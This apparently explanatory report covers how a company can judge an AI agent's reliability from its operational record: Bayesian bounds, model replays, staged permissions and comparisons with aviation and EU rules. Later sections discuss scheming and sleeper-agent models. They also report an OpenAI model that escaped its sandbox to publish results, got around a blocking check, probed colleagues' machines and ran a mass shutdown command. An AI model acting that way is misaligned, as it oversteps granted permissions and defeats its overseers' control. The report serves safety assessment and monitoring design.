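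Bishop and colleagues report that when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for its protection software. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Later testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

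### Confidence from cautious early use

Confidence in a permanent claim about safety grows slowly. Self-driving cars, for example, would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95 per cent confident that they cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. Strigini (2021) puts this at 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles. The conservative Bayesian method reduces the distance to 69 million miles, but only for someone who is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that target.

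Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, instead calculate how much further a system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this distance the confidence horizon. Operation without accidents extends the horizon, which justifies more operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same idea to aircraft. The evidence before certification needs to cover only a small fleet's first six months, which help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

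The company can make a rough version of this calculation with the uniform prior. After n clean calls, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 6,400 clean calls, this chance stays above 90 per cent for the next 711 calls, or about 27 days. If the agent's workload doubled, it would make those 711 calls in half the time. Bishop and colleagues find the same effect in fleets of cars. Measured in months, the horizon of a growing fleet lengthens more slowly than that of a fleet of constant size.

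The method assumes that each demand carries the same risk, independently of the others. It limits the risk in each period rather than over the whole life of the system. If the company accepts a 10 per cent chance of an error in each of five successive periods, it has only a 59 per cent chance of getting through all five without one. It must therefore be able to afford an early error, so the ceiling on payments still matters.

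### Which calls belong in the record

Daniels and Tudor reject this kind of statistics for most software. They argue that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those circumstances recur, so there is no constant probability to estimate. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs, works 65,535 times, and fails on the next run because the counter has reached its limit. Bishop and colleagues accept that software fails systematically, but reply that nobody knows in advance which inputs cause failure or when they will arrive, and that a probability describes this uncertainty.

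The counter example shows that the reply works only if past inputs resemble future ones. A record therefore has to meet several conditions before the company can put the recorded calls into the formula.

All the calls must come from the same version of the system. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless someone can show why the old results still apply. If the company rewrote the agent's instructions after five months, only the last three months would certainly count. The 2,400 calls from those months would show an error rate below about 1 in 800. An earlier version's record can help, but *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) finds that even very good records of similar products raise confidence in a new one only modestly.

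The mix of calls must stay the same too, because the 6,400 calls were of several kinds and a model may handle one kind much better than another.

| Kind of call | Clean calls in eight months | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to suppliers | 2,720 | About 1 in 910 |
| Permanent deletions | 2,400 | About 1 in 800 |
| Payments | 1,120 | About 1 in 370 |
| Changes to folder access | 80 | About 1 in 27 |
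| Public notices | 80 | About 1 in 27 |

The overall bound of 1 in 2,100 holds only for this mix of tasks. If the company gives the agent twice as many access changes, it relies more on the part of the record with the least evidence.

Some inputs may never have occurred. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, eight months of invoices may not include the end of a financial year. A million one-hour runs also don't show that the software can run for two hours.

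Popov (2013) points out in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems…* that a good record in one setting does not guarantee reliability in another. It can still support an initial expectation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) quantifies this for self-driving cars. With 200 clean cases in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899. Beyond a certain point, more cases from the old setting added almost nothing.

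A call counts as clean only if someone would have noticed an error. If people notice only a share d of errors, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). Suppose suppliers report only one in ten emails that wrongly disclose a competitor's prices. Then 2,720 emails without a complaint show only that fewer than about 1 in 90 disclosed prices. The company could improve this by having someone read a random sample of sent emails and counting only those.

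Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a good log should record the software version, the conditions and the input for every decision, and that someone should judge each decision by a rule fixed in advance. Logs that leave out what kind of failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

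They also point out that an intervention changes what happens next. If a car brakes and nothing goes wrong, this does not prove that it needed to brake. Similarly, if a person approved the agent's payments, a month without a wrong payment may mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the person stopped them all. To tell which, the company has to log what the agent proposed as well as what was sent.

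The calls must also be independent of one another. Suppose the 6,400 calls came from 640 situations, each repeated ten times, and the model always got all ten right or all ten wrong. The record would contain only 640 independent observations, and the bound would be about 1 in 210. Pan and colleagues show a milder version of this problem with reports of test cars leaving self-driving mode. Waymo's rate of these events appeared to fall slightly over time. When the analysis allowed for events that bunch together, the uncertainty grew by about 40 per cent, and the apparent fall could have been chance.

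A longer clean record may become less reassuring if nobody knows how far the calls depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that conservative confidence in a failure rate can eventually fall as clean tests accumulate. One explanation is that a very long clean run could also occur because the tests keep repeating the same result. The problem disappears if the software may have no faults, which an assessor might argue for a short program but hardly for a language model.

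### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A record shows whether each call succeeded, but not how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this closeness by estimating the probability that each of many requests will produce a particular bad response. A request that produces the bad response once in 1,000 attempts will probably look harmless if a tester tries it once, but the tester can detect the risk by sampling many answers.

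They then look at the requests with the highest probabilities. The highest value found rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so they can extend the trend to many more requests. With this method they anticipated several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

The company could similarly run several hundred old invoices through the new model many times each. This would show which invoices the model sometimes misreads, even if it read them all correctly the first time. The forecast would apply only to errors the company knew to look for and to invoices like those it tested. It would also be less certain for long runs, in which an early mistake changes what the agent sees later.

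### Good behaviour when little is at stake

All these methods assume that a model's behaviour in recorded calls is a guide to its behaviour in later ones. The record could mislead if it consists mostly of low-stakes cases and the model behaves well in those but differently when the stakes are high. A model might do this if it can sometimes tell how high the stakes are, for example from the size of a payment or the permissions it holds, and has an aim or a learned habit that leads it to change its behaviour accordingly.

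If all three are true, a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one produce the same clean record. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change the odds between them. If the company first thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the model would misuse any large payment, it should still think so after 6,400 small ones.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model that understands its training could behave as its trainers want so that it can pursue other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the probability of this at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

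*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour. A company that had used such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have had a clean record. But the researchers trained the models to do this deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by itself.

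One reply is that many errors have nothing to do with hidden aims. A model that confuses two suppliers with similar names will do so for small invoices as well as large ones, so the record is good evidence about such errors, even though the argument limits what else the company can conclude from it.

Another reply is that current models seem to pay little attention to the stakes. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, agents refused tasks about equally often whether or not the tasks would change anything. This is weak evidence against the second premise, because the tasks were simulated and a model with a hidden aim would have had no reason to reveal it there.

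The company can do more about the third premise. It can include large payments in shadow runs, although a model that recognises the trial may behave better there than in real use. It can also let the agent act alone only on payments of the size its record covers. If nearly all the recorded payments were below $2,000, the record supports only those, and raising the limit to $10,000 means starting a new count for payments above $2,000.

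## Judging how new a model is and what its predecessor's record is worth

The company's 6,400 clean calls come from the model it wants to replace. To judge how new the successor is, the company has to work out how much of that evidence still applies. All of it would apply if the successor were the same model with a new label, and none of it would if the two had nothing in common.

How new a model is depends on what has changed in the model and in how it is used, not only on its age. A two-year-old model is new to a company that has just connected it to a bank account. A model released last week may differ little from its predecessor if the developer only corrected how it writes dates.

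### What the company can check

| What to check | Where to look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in training | The developer's description of the model | Side effects that the developer did not intend or notice |
| Jumps in benchmark scores or in the length of task the model can finish | Published test results | Changes in how the model behaves when it could do harm |
| Disagreement between the old and new models | A replay of recorded tasks | Errors that both models make, and situations only the new one would get into |
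| New tools or longer runs | The company's own settings | Changes in the model itself |
| Time in use elsewhere | The release date and reports from other users | Errors that nobody noticed, and kinds of work that few others do |

Benchmark scores are the easiest of these to obtain, but a small change in scores can accompany a large change in conduct. Suppose the successor gets one irreversible call in 500 wrong, which is 25 times the acceptable rate. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with one such call each, it would lose about one task, or 0.2 percentage points, which is probably too small a drop to attract attention. Scores and conduct can also move in opposite directions, as Liu and colleagues found with newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families.

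A large jump in scores is also a warning because staff tend to give a more capable model longer and harder work, so the predecessor's record covers less of what the new model does. OpenAI's model for long tasks, mentioned earlier, showed failures in internal use that shorter tests had missed.

The replay tells the company most about its own work. For each recorded call, the company gives the successor everything the old model had read by that point and notes which call it proposes. Let d be the share of calls on which the two models choose different actions. On those recorded tasks,

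new error rate ≤ old error rate + d

because the successor can only make an error the old model didn't make where the two differ. If the old calls were right, a person needs to look only at the differences. Leaving out emails, the record contains 3,680 irreversible calls. If the models differ on 2 per cent of them, someone has to check 74 calls for about $300, instead of all 3,680 for $14,720. Emails need separate treatment, since two models almost never write the same one. Someone would have to read a sample.

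The company should also run the old model twice on the same tasks. If the two runs differ on 1.5 per cent of calls, a 2 per cent difference between the old model and its successor is a small change.

If the old model paid a wrong account and nobody noticed, a successor that pays the same account will seem right in a replay. Each replayed call also starts from the point the old model had reached, so the replay doesn't test situations the successor's own earlier choices would lead to. Even a perfect replay of all 6,400 calls would give the successor a record no better than its predecessor's.

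A company may also be using a new model without knowing it. A provider can put a new version behind an existing name, or change the safeguards around it, and the company's software will keep calling it as before. The company should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, it can replay the same few hundred calls every week and treat the model as new if its answers suddenly differ more often from earlier ones.

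### How existing rules draw the line

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers who sign it will do this. They can do less assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model.

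The earlier model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or if the developer took it through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

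The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

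The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the new model qualifies, the developer need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Under the condition on scores, a higher score counts against the successor because the Code addresses harms that grow with capability. The company's new model might fail this condition simply because it has better test results than the old one. This is sensible for cyberattacks but less so for invoices, where a higher score may just mean fewer mistakes. The other two conditions suit the company better, especially the one about tendencies and tools.

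The Code also limits gradual drift. A model that was excused from part of the assessment because it resembled a reference model has not completed the full process, so it apparently can't become the reference for the next one. The company can copy this rule by comparing each new version with the last one it tested fully, rather than with the one it used last month. Otherwise, five small changes could add up to a large one that no one has tested.

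In comparisons between models, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version, and it counts any difference in tools or safeguards as making a separate version. A company that sets permissions needs to distinguish versions just as strictly.

The exemption could be broad in practice. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. According to the European Commission, the whole safety chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models. It places no duty on companies that only use these models.

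*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, encourages developers to renew their safety processes after a "significantly enhanced update". An update may count as one if it drastically extends the model's design, knowledge or capabilities, creates risks that need further evaluation, or meaningfully widens what people can do with the model, for good or ill. One example is connecting the model to live databases. This changes what the model can access but need not involve retraining, so a company could do it itself in an afternoon.

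These criteria use words such as "drastically" and "meaningfully" without setting thresholds, so two honest people could classify the same update differently. The guidance also has an outdated test: it lists the ability to carry out commands or take direct action in the real world as one possible sign of a frontier model, the most advanced category. Every model that runs an agent can now do this, so it no longer distinguishes new models from familiar ones.

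### When a replacement is thought to be better

Engineers often argue that a replacement must be at least as good as the old system because its builders kept what worked and fixed known faults. Some regulators accept versions of this argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least at its previous level.

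Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, made the argument precise to see how much it supports. Let p_A and p_B be the unknown failure probabilities of the old and new systems. The assessor has to state a confidence c that the new system is no worse:

P(p_B ≤ p_A) = c

This leaves open how bad the new system would be if it were worse. As in the calculation by Bishop and colleagues, the worst case is that it would then fail every time. So if the assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is a, the expected failure probability of the new one, before any tests, is at most

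1 − c(1 − a)

If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse can claim no better than about a 1 in 10 chance of failure per demand. Even an assessor who is certain of this can claim no better than 1 in 1,000, because the new system may be exactly as good as the old one.

In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability is about 1 in 195 after ten tests without a failure, and about 1 in 960 after 1,000. Further clean tests barely lower it, and it never falls below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system fails no more often than that and that the new one is no worse. Both claims are still true if the new system fails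 exactly once in 1,000 demands.

To claim more, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system is much better than 1 in 1,000. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor has a full set of beliefs about the old system's failure probability, which averages 1 in 1,000 but may be far lower. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse, 100,000 clean runs support a claim of about 1 in 8,800. Under the ordinary rule, which ignores the old system, only 40,394 clean runs are needed to support the same figure at 99 per cent confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 clean runs support a claim of about 1 in 38,000, compared with about 175,000 runs under the ordinary rule.

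The comparison is rough, since it sets a worst-case average against an upper bound, and Littlewood and colleagues stress that they chose their numbers arbitrarily. But it shows how much a 10 per cent doubt can limit a claim. With that doubt, the claim in the example can never get below about 1 in 11,700, so a company that holds these beliefs and needs 1 in 12,500 could not get there however long it kept checking.

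The paper also warns that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can still underestimate the risk by applying their beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one and updating them with clean runs. In the same example, this seemingly cautious shortcut gives about 1 in 12,100 after 10,000 clean runs, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is about 1 in 7,200. The difference arises because a very bad system would soon fail a test, but a new system that improves on it may be just good enough to survive thousands of runs.

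The result also applies when the system stays the same and its use changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new setting is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which was part of its navigation equipment. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it.

### The company's 10 per cent

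The company can now work out what its old model's record is worth. Assume for the moment that the present model is good enough, and that the company is 90 per cent sure that the successor is no worse. The other 10 per cent is the chance of a hidden flaw that causes errors at a rate q. To begin with, suppose also that a successor without the flaw never errs. After n clean calls, the expected error rate is

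0.1q(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

If the flaw causes one error in 100 calls, the expected error rate starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls below the break-even rate of 1 in 12,500 after about 260 clean calls. If it causes one error in 500 calls, the expected error rate starts lower, at 1 in 5,000, but takes about 490 clean calls to fall below break-even, because a flawed model that errs less often is more likely to pass a trial by luck.

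No flaw could require a wait much longer than 490 calls. Rarer flaws are harder to detect but also do less harm, and if a flaw causes fewer than one error in 1,250 calls, a 10 per cent chance that the model has it is already acceptable on average.

At 800 irreversible calls a month, 490 calls take 18 days. With no predecessor, the company needed 37,500 clean calls, or 47 months, but that figure was for an upper bound on the error rate, while the 490 is for an average. The fairer comparison is with the 12,500 calls, or 16 months, that the average required when the company treated all error rates as equally likely. The remaining difference comes from the company's initial confidence in the successor. It was 90 per cent sure before the first call that the model had no such flaw, and 490 clean calls raise that to about 96 per cent.

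The company can't expect even a good successor to make no errors. If a good one errs once in 50,000 calls, the company needs about 290 clean calls instead of 260, and 640 instead of 490. If a good one errs once in 12,500 calls, which is exactly the break-even rate, no number of clean calls will bring the average below that rate. The present model's record therefore helps only if its error rate is well below the break-even rate.

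The next table gives the number of clean calls that would be enough, whatever the flaw's error rate, for each level of doubt the company might have. The figure of 1 in 50,000 stays the same throughout.

| Chance that the successor is worse | Clean calls needed | Time at 800 calls a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 60 | 2 days |
| 10% | About 650 | 25 days |
| 50% | About 4,600 | 6 months |
| 90% | About 18,350 | 23 months |

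So the company's decision depends mainly on a number that nobody has measured. Littlewood and colleagues know of no practical case where anyone has put a figure on this kind of confidence. They suggest that 50 per cent would be cautious when programmers have fixed a fault, since repairs more often help than harm. But a new AI model is usually a much bigger change than a repair.

The company could use earlier upgrades to estimate the chance that the next one makes things worse. By the same formula that gave 1/(n + 2) for calls, that chance would be 1 in 10 after eight upgrades that made nothing worse. Few companies have used agents long enough to have seen eight upgrades, and fewer still could say for certain that none of them made things worse. The tests by Liu and colleagues are less encouraging, because newer models were worse at stopping in two of the four families they compared. Four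 families are too few to give a rate, and stopping is only part of what the company cares about. Still, anyone who claims 10 per cent should be able to explain why this upgrade is less risky than the ones in those tests.

The assumption that the present model errs as rarely as once in 50,000 calls is just as weak. Its 6,400 clean calls show only an error rate below about 1 in 2,100, and by Littlewood and colleagues' reasoning, that bound alone can never justify a claim of 1 in 12,500 for the successor. The company needs some other evidence for the assumption. In the worst case, doubt about the present model adds to doubt about the successor. If the company is 95 per cent sure of the present model and 90 per cent sure that the successor is no worse, the total doubt is 15 per cent, and it needs about 1,000 clean calls.

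Even so, the calculation is useful for planning a trial. A shadow run of 650 calls takes less than a month and costs $2,600 in checks, which is cheap if the company can defend its estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a flaw. If it can't, it should plan for a six-month run. If the successor proposes a wrong payment early in the run, the company should stop treating it as an improved version of the old model. A single early error raises the chance of the flaw from 10 to about 92 per cent, assuming the flaw causes one error in 500 calls and a good model errs once in 50,000.

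### How twin-engine aircraft came to fly further from an airport

Aviation regulators have made a similar judgement about new aircraft. A crew can't replace an engine that fails over the ocean, so the risk depends on how far the aircraft is from a place to land. US rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight, on one engine, of an adequate airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised more. As engines became more reliable, the FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes under guidance from 1985, and up to 180 minutes from 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

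The FAA approved each combination of airframe and engine separately, so an engine that did well on one aircraft did not automatically qualify on another. The airline also had to qualify, which normally took a year of experience with the combination before it could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could move to 180.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the part of the airworthiness rules that covers these approvals, sets thresholds for the combination's record across all airlines worldwide. Its engines must have run for at least 250,000 hours in total, a figure still in the rules in September 2026. Their rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over twelve months, must also be low enough.

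| Longest flying time from an airport | Highest rate of engine shutdowns |
|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 engine-hours |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 1 in 100,000 engine-hours |

To qualify for 120 minutes, a manufacturer whose engines shut down more than once in 50,000 hours must also list the corrections that would reduce shutdowns to that rate.

These thresholds rest on much more evidence than the company has. At the rate required for 180 minutes, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five shutdowns, enough to give some idea of the true rate and what causes the shutdowns. The company would need 62,500 irreversible calls to expect five errors at its own error limit.

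The FAA may accept fewer than 250,000 hours if the manufacturer can point to experience with other aircraft, but the new combination's own hours must still make up a significant part of the total. The company could likewise let the old model's record shorten the successor's trial, but not replace it.

Boeing wanted its 777 to be approved to fly up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport from the day it entered service, before it had any service record. In 1994 the FAA issued special conditions that allowed this. According to a 2003 notice in the Federal Register, the conditions replaced service experience with five things: design for reliability, lessons from earlier aircraft, tests, demonstrated reliability and a system for tracking problems. The FAA considered none of them sufficient alone. The tests included running the engine and its surrounding equipment through 3,000 simulated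 flights and flying an aircraft through 1,000 more.

By the time the Federal Register notice appeared, the FAA had reviewed the 777's early service and found that inspecting the tested engines more thoroughly could have uncovered most of the early types of engine failure. Inspectors had noted the condition of certain parts but recorded it as a minor deviation from normal, and similar parts later caused shutdowns and diversions in service. The FAA therefore began requiring manufacturers to take the engine apart after the test and work out what any abnormal wear might lead to. The equivalent for an AI model is to investigate every odd proposal in a shadow run, including those that would have done no harm.

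A manufacturer can now also combine the two routes. It needs only 15,000 engine-hours in service if it meets most of the requirements for approval by testing.

The comparison with AI models fails in several ways. An engine shutdown is serious, but an aircraft normally survives it because it has a second engine. Regulators can therefore count shutdowns and limit them long before anyone dies. The company could likewise count small mistakes, such as wrong stock records, but nobody knows how many of those to expect for each wrong payment.

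A second engine protects an aircraft because two engines seldom fail at the same time for separate reasons. Two copies of one AI model are much more likely to misread the same invoice, so a second copy gives much less protection than a second engine does.

Engines stay the same for long enough to build up a record, and manufacturers have to document changes that affect the approval. Developers release new AI models every few months and can change a model without renaming it. An airframe-engine combination that takes years to collect 250,000 engine-hours may still have decades of service ahead, but by the time an AI model had a comparable record, it would probably be close to retirement.

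No inspection of a language model can yet show which invoices it will misread, whereas inspectors can take an engine apart and see a worn bearing before it fails.

Finally, the FAA judges an airplane-engine combination on pooled evidence from every engine-hour flown in the world, and it can withdraw its approval if shutdowns become too frequent. Companies that use the same AI model have no shared count of irreversible calls and errors. The provider may know how many calls its customers' agents have made, but usually only the customers know which payments went to the wrong account.

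## Widening a new model's permissions in stages

The company can widen the successor's permissions one step at a time instead of checking every irreversible call or none. At each step, it lets the model do only as much as it could tolerate going wrong. The company has already set up the store that keeps deleted files for thirty days, which leaves 500 irreversible calls a month: 340 emails, 140 payments, 10 changes to folder access and 10 public notices.

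*Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, requires agencies to plan a phased roll-out. For example, an agency might send some work to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Under the standard, agencies should also record why they deployed or updated a system.

### A ladder for the company's successor model

The company should fill in the table below before the shadow run starts, for the same reason it sets its error rate before the tests. The limits and job titles are invented, like the rest of the example.

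| Step | Evidence needed to enter | Who signs | Largest loss while there | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow run | The developer's results and the company's own tests | Operations manager | $5,000 spent on checks | A wrong irreversible proposal, which restarts the count |
| 2. Reversible actions alone | 150 clean proposals of each kind that changes something | Head of the department that owns the records | $80,000, if a whole day's changes are wrong | More than one error in 50, or a restoration that fails |
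| 3. Irreversible actions with approval | 650 clean irreversible proposals | Heads of operations and finance | $40,000 per payment, the most one approver can sign for; no fixed limit for emails | One wrong proposal, even if the approver catches it |
| 4. Irreversible actions under limits | 500 clean payments under $2,000 | Finance director and head of security | $20,000 in payments | One wrong payment, or any attempt to get round a limit |
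| 5. Unattended use | 2,500 clean payments between $2,000 and $10,000 | The company's directors | $210,000 in payments | The same as in step 4 |

Whoever approves wider permissions for the model should answer for the loss if that step goes wrong. A manager whose budget benefits from fewer checks should not be the only one to approve it.

During the **shadow run**, the old model keeps doing the work while the successor makes proposals. Someone checks 650 proposals for irreversible actions, which take 39 days to accumulate, and 150 proposals for each of the four kinds of reversible change (stock corrections, drafts, orders and deletions). At $4 each, these 1,250 checks cost $5,000. The figure of 650 is based on the company's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the successor is worse than the old model.

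**Reversible actions alone.** The successor can now make about 9,500 reversible changes a month, or about 320 a day, and its tools stop it at 400 a day. If all 400 were wrong and each cost $200 to fix, the company would lose $80,000 in a day. Restoring many records at once should cost much less, but cheap errors can still add up, so they need a daily limit too. Someone also has to check a sample of the changes each day and read the weekly list of deleted files.

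Most of the possible savings come from this step. Checking 9,500 changes would cost $38,000 a month, while checking the 500 irreversible calls costs $2,000. The company therefore has little to gain by hurrying through the later steps, unless delays are expensive.

**Irreversible actions with approval.** A person checks each irreversible call before it goes ahead. Each check costs $4, the same as in the shadow run, but any error the approver misses now takes effect. If the company skipped the shadow run and started here, with a successor that gets one irreversible call in 500 wrong and an approver who misses three errors in ten, it would lose an average of $15,000 a month. The same misses in a shadow run would cost nothing.

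**Irreversible actions under limits.** Limiting the payment amount also reduces the evidence the company needs. If no unattended payment can exceed $2,000, a wrong one costs at most about that much, and the break-even error rate rises from 1 in 12,500 to 4/2,000, or 1 in 500. By the calculation that treated all error rates as equally likely, about 500 payments without an error are then enough. If 135 of the 140 monthly payments are under $2,000, the shadow run has already supplied about 175 of these, and the third step supplies the rest in about ten weeks.

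Errors can come in batches, so the payment tool also needs a limit on its total payments. A daily limit of $20,000 would still allow $140,000 to go out in a week when nobody checked. It is safer to stop the tool whenever it has made $20,000 in payments that staff have not yet matched with suppliers' statements. The loss then cannot exceed $20,000, however long staff take to notice the errors.

Emails have no amount to limit, but the company can restrict their content. The mail tool might fill in a fixed form with an order number and a delivery date from the supplier's record, and send it only to the address on file. At worst, such an email gives a supplier the wrong date. Emails with free text still go to a person.

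In **unattended use**, the ceilings of $10,000 per payment and $30,000 a day still apply, so the company can lose $210,000 if it matches payments with statements once a week. For payments of up to $10,000, the break-even error rate is 1 in 2,500. The company makes only five payments a month above $2,000, so collecting 2,500 error-free ones would take more than 41 years. Checking those five costs $20 a month, so the company can leave them at the third step permanently. The same applies to the access changes and public notices, which cost $80 a month to check. Different kinds of call can stay on different steps, and no model has to reach the top step.

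When the model version, an instruction or a tool changes, the affected calls go back to the first step. Providers sometimes replace a model without telling customers, so *Statement 35* also says agencies should understand automatic updates and know whether they can switch them off.

An attempt to get around a limit is more serious than an ordinary mistake, even if it fails. Steps 4 and 5 are only as safe as the limits, and a model that works around one limit might work around the others.

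### OpenAI's model for long tasks

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited use of it inside the company, under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

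In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only in Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results.

OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The post falls into class R4 of Waghmare and Sufi's classification, and the damage was small only because of what the model happened to publish.

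In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automatic check blocked its first attempt. The model then found a way past the check and said so openly, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Each step looked acceptable by itself, so a person approving calls one at a time might have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

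- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further. OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training for this kept the model within its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

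To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI doesn't give the numbers. The model may not have repeated the same actions in the replays, since its behaviour varies and OpenAI could not recreate every situation exactly.

OpenAI rated all three actions that the safeguards missed as low-severity. In one, the model started a second coding session in a less protected mode than it needed. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter some of their colleagues' machines. In the third, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out.

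The last of these deserves a higher rating. The command did no harm only because it failed, and it might succeed next time. Someone deciding on permissions should rate a missed action by the harm it could have done. By that standard, the replay showed that the monitor could still miss a destructive command.

OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Those few weeks in one closely watched use were therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's models behaved elsewhere.

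OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident as well. According to Business Today, OpenAI's expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had originally reached Hugging Face's systems. This is a good result, but the engineers who expanded the monitoring already knew about the incident, so the replay can't show whether it would catch a new kind of failure.

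### OpenAI's scheme of November 2026

The three stages described at the start come from a scheme OpenAI published on 18 November. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Extra checks before entry |
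|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | None from an earlier stage |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model |
| External deployment | Customers and their systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards | Wider tests, outside testers for the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use |

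Classifiers are programs that judge requests and the model's actions, and block dangerous ones. OpenAI changes its safeguards between stages because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Once staff use the model for real work, isolation no longer protects much, and OpenAI depends more on how the model behaves. OpenAI calls the move to real work a large change in risk.

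The reviewers under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* belong to the company. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's stages differ mainly in who uses the model, while the deploying company's steps differ in what the model is allowed to do. In OpenAI's second stage, the model gets access to reversible and irreversible actions at the same time, although staff who use OpenAI's coding agent must normally let Auto-Review send risky actions back to them. Even after a model has passed all three stages, a customer should begin with a shadow run, because none of OpenAI's reviews covered the customer's bank account.

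### Pauses and withheld models

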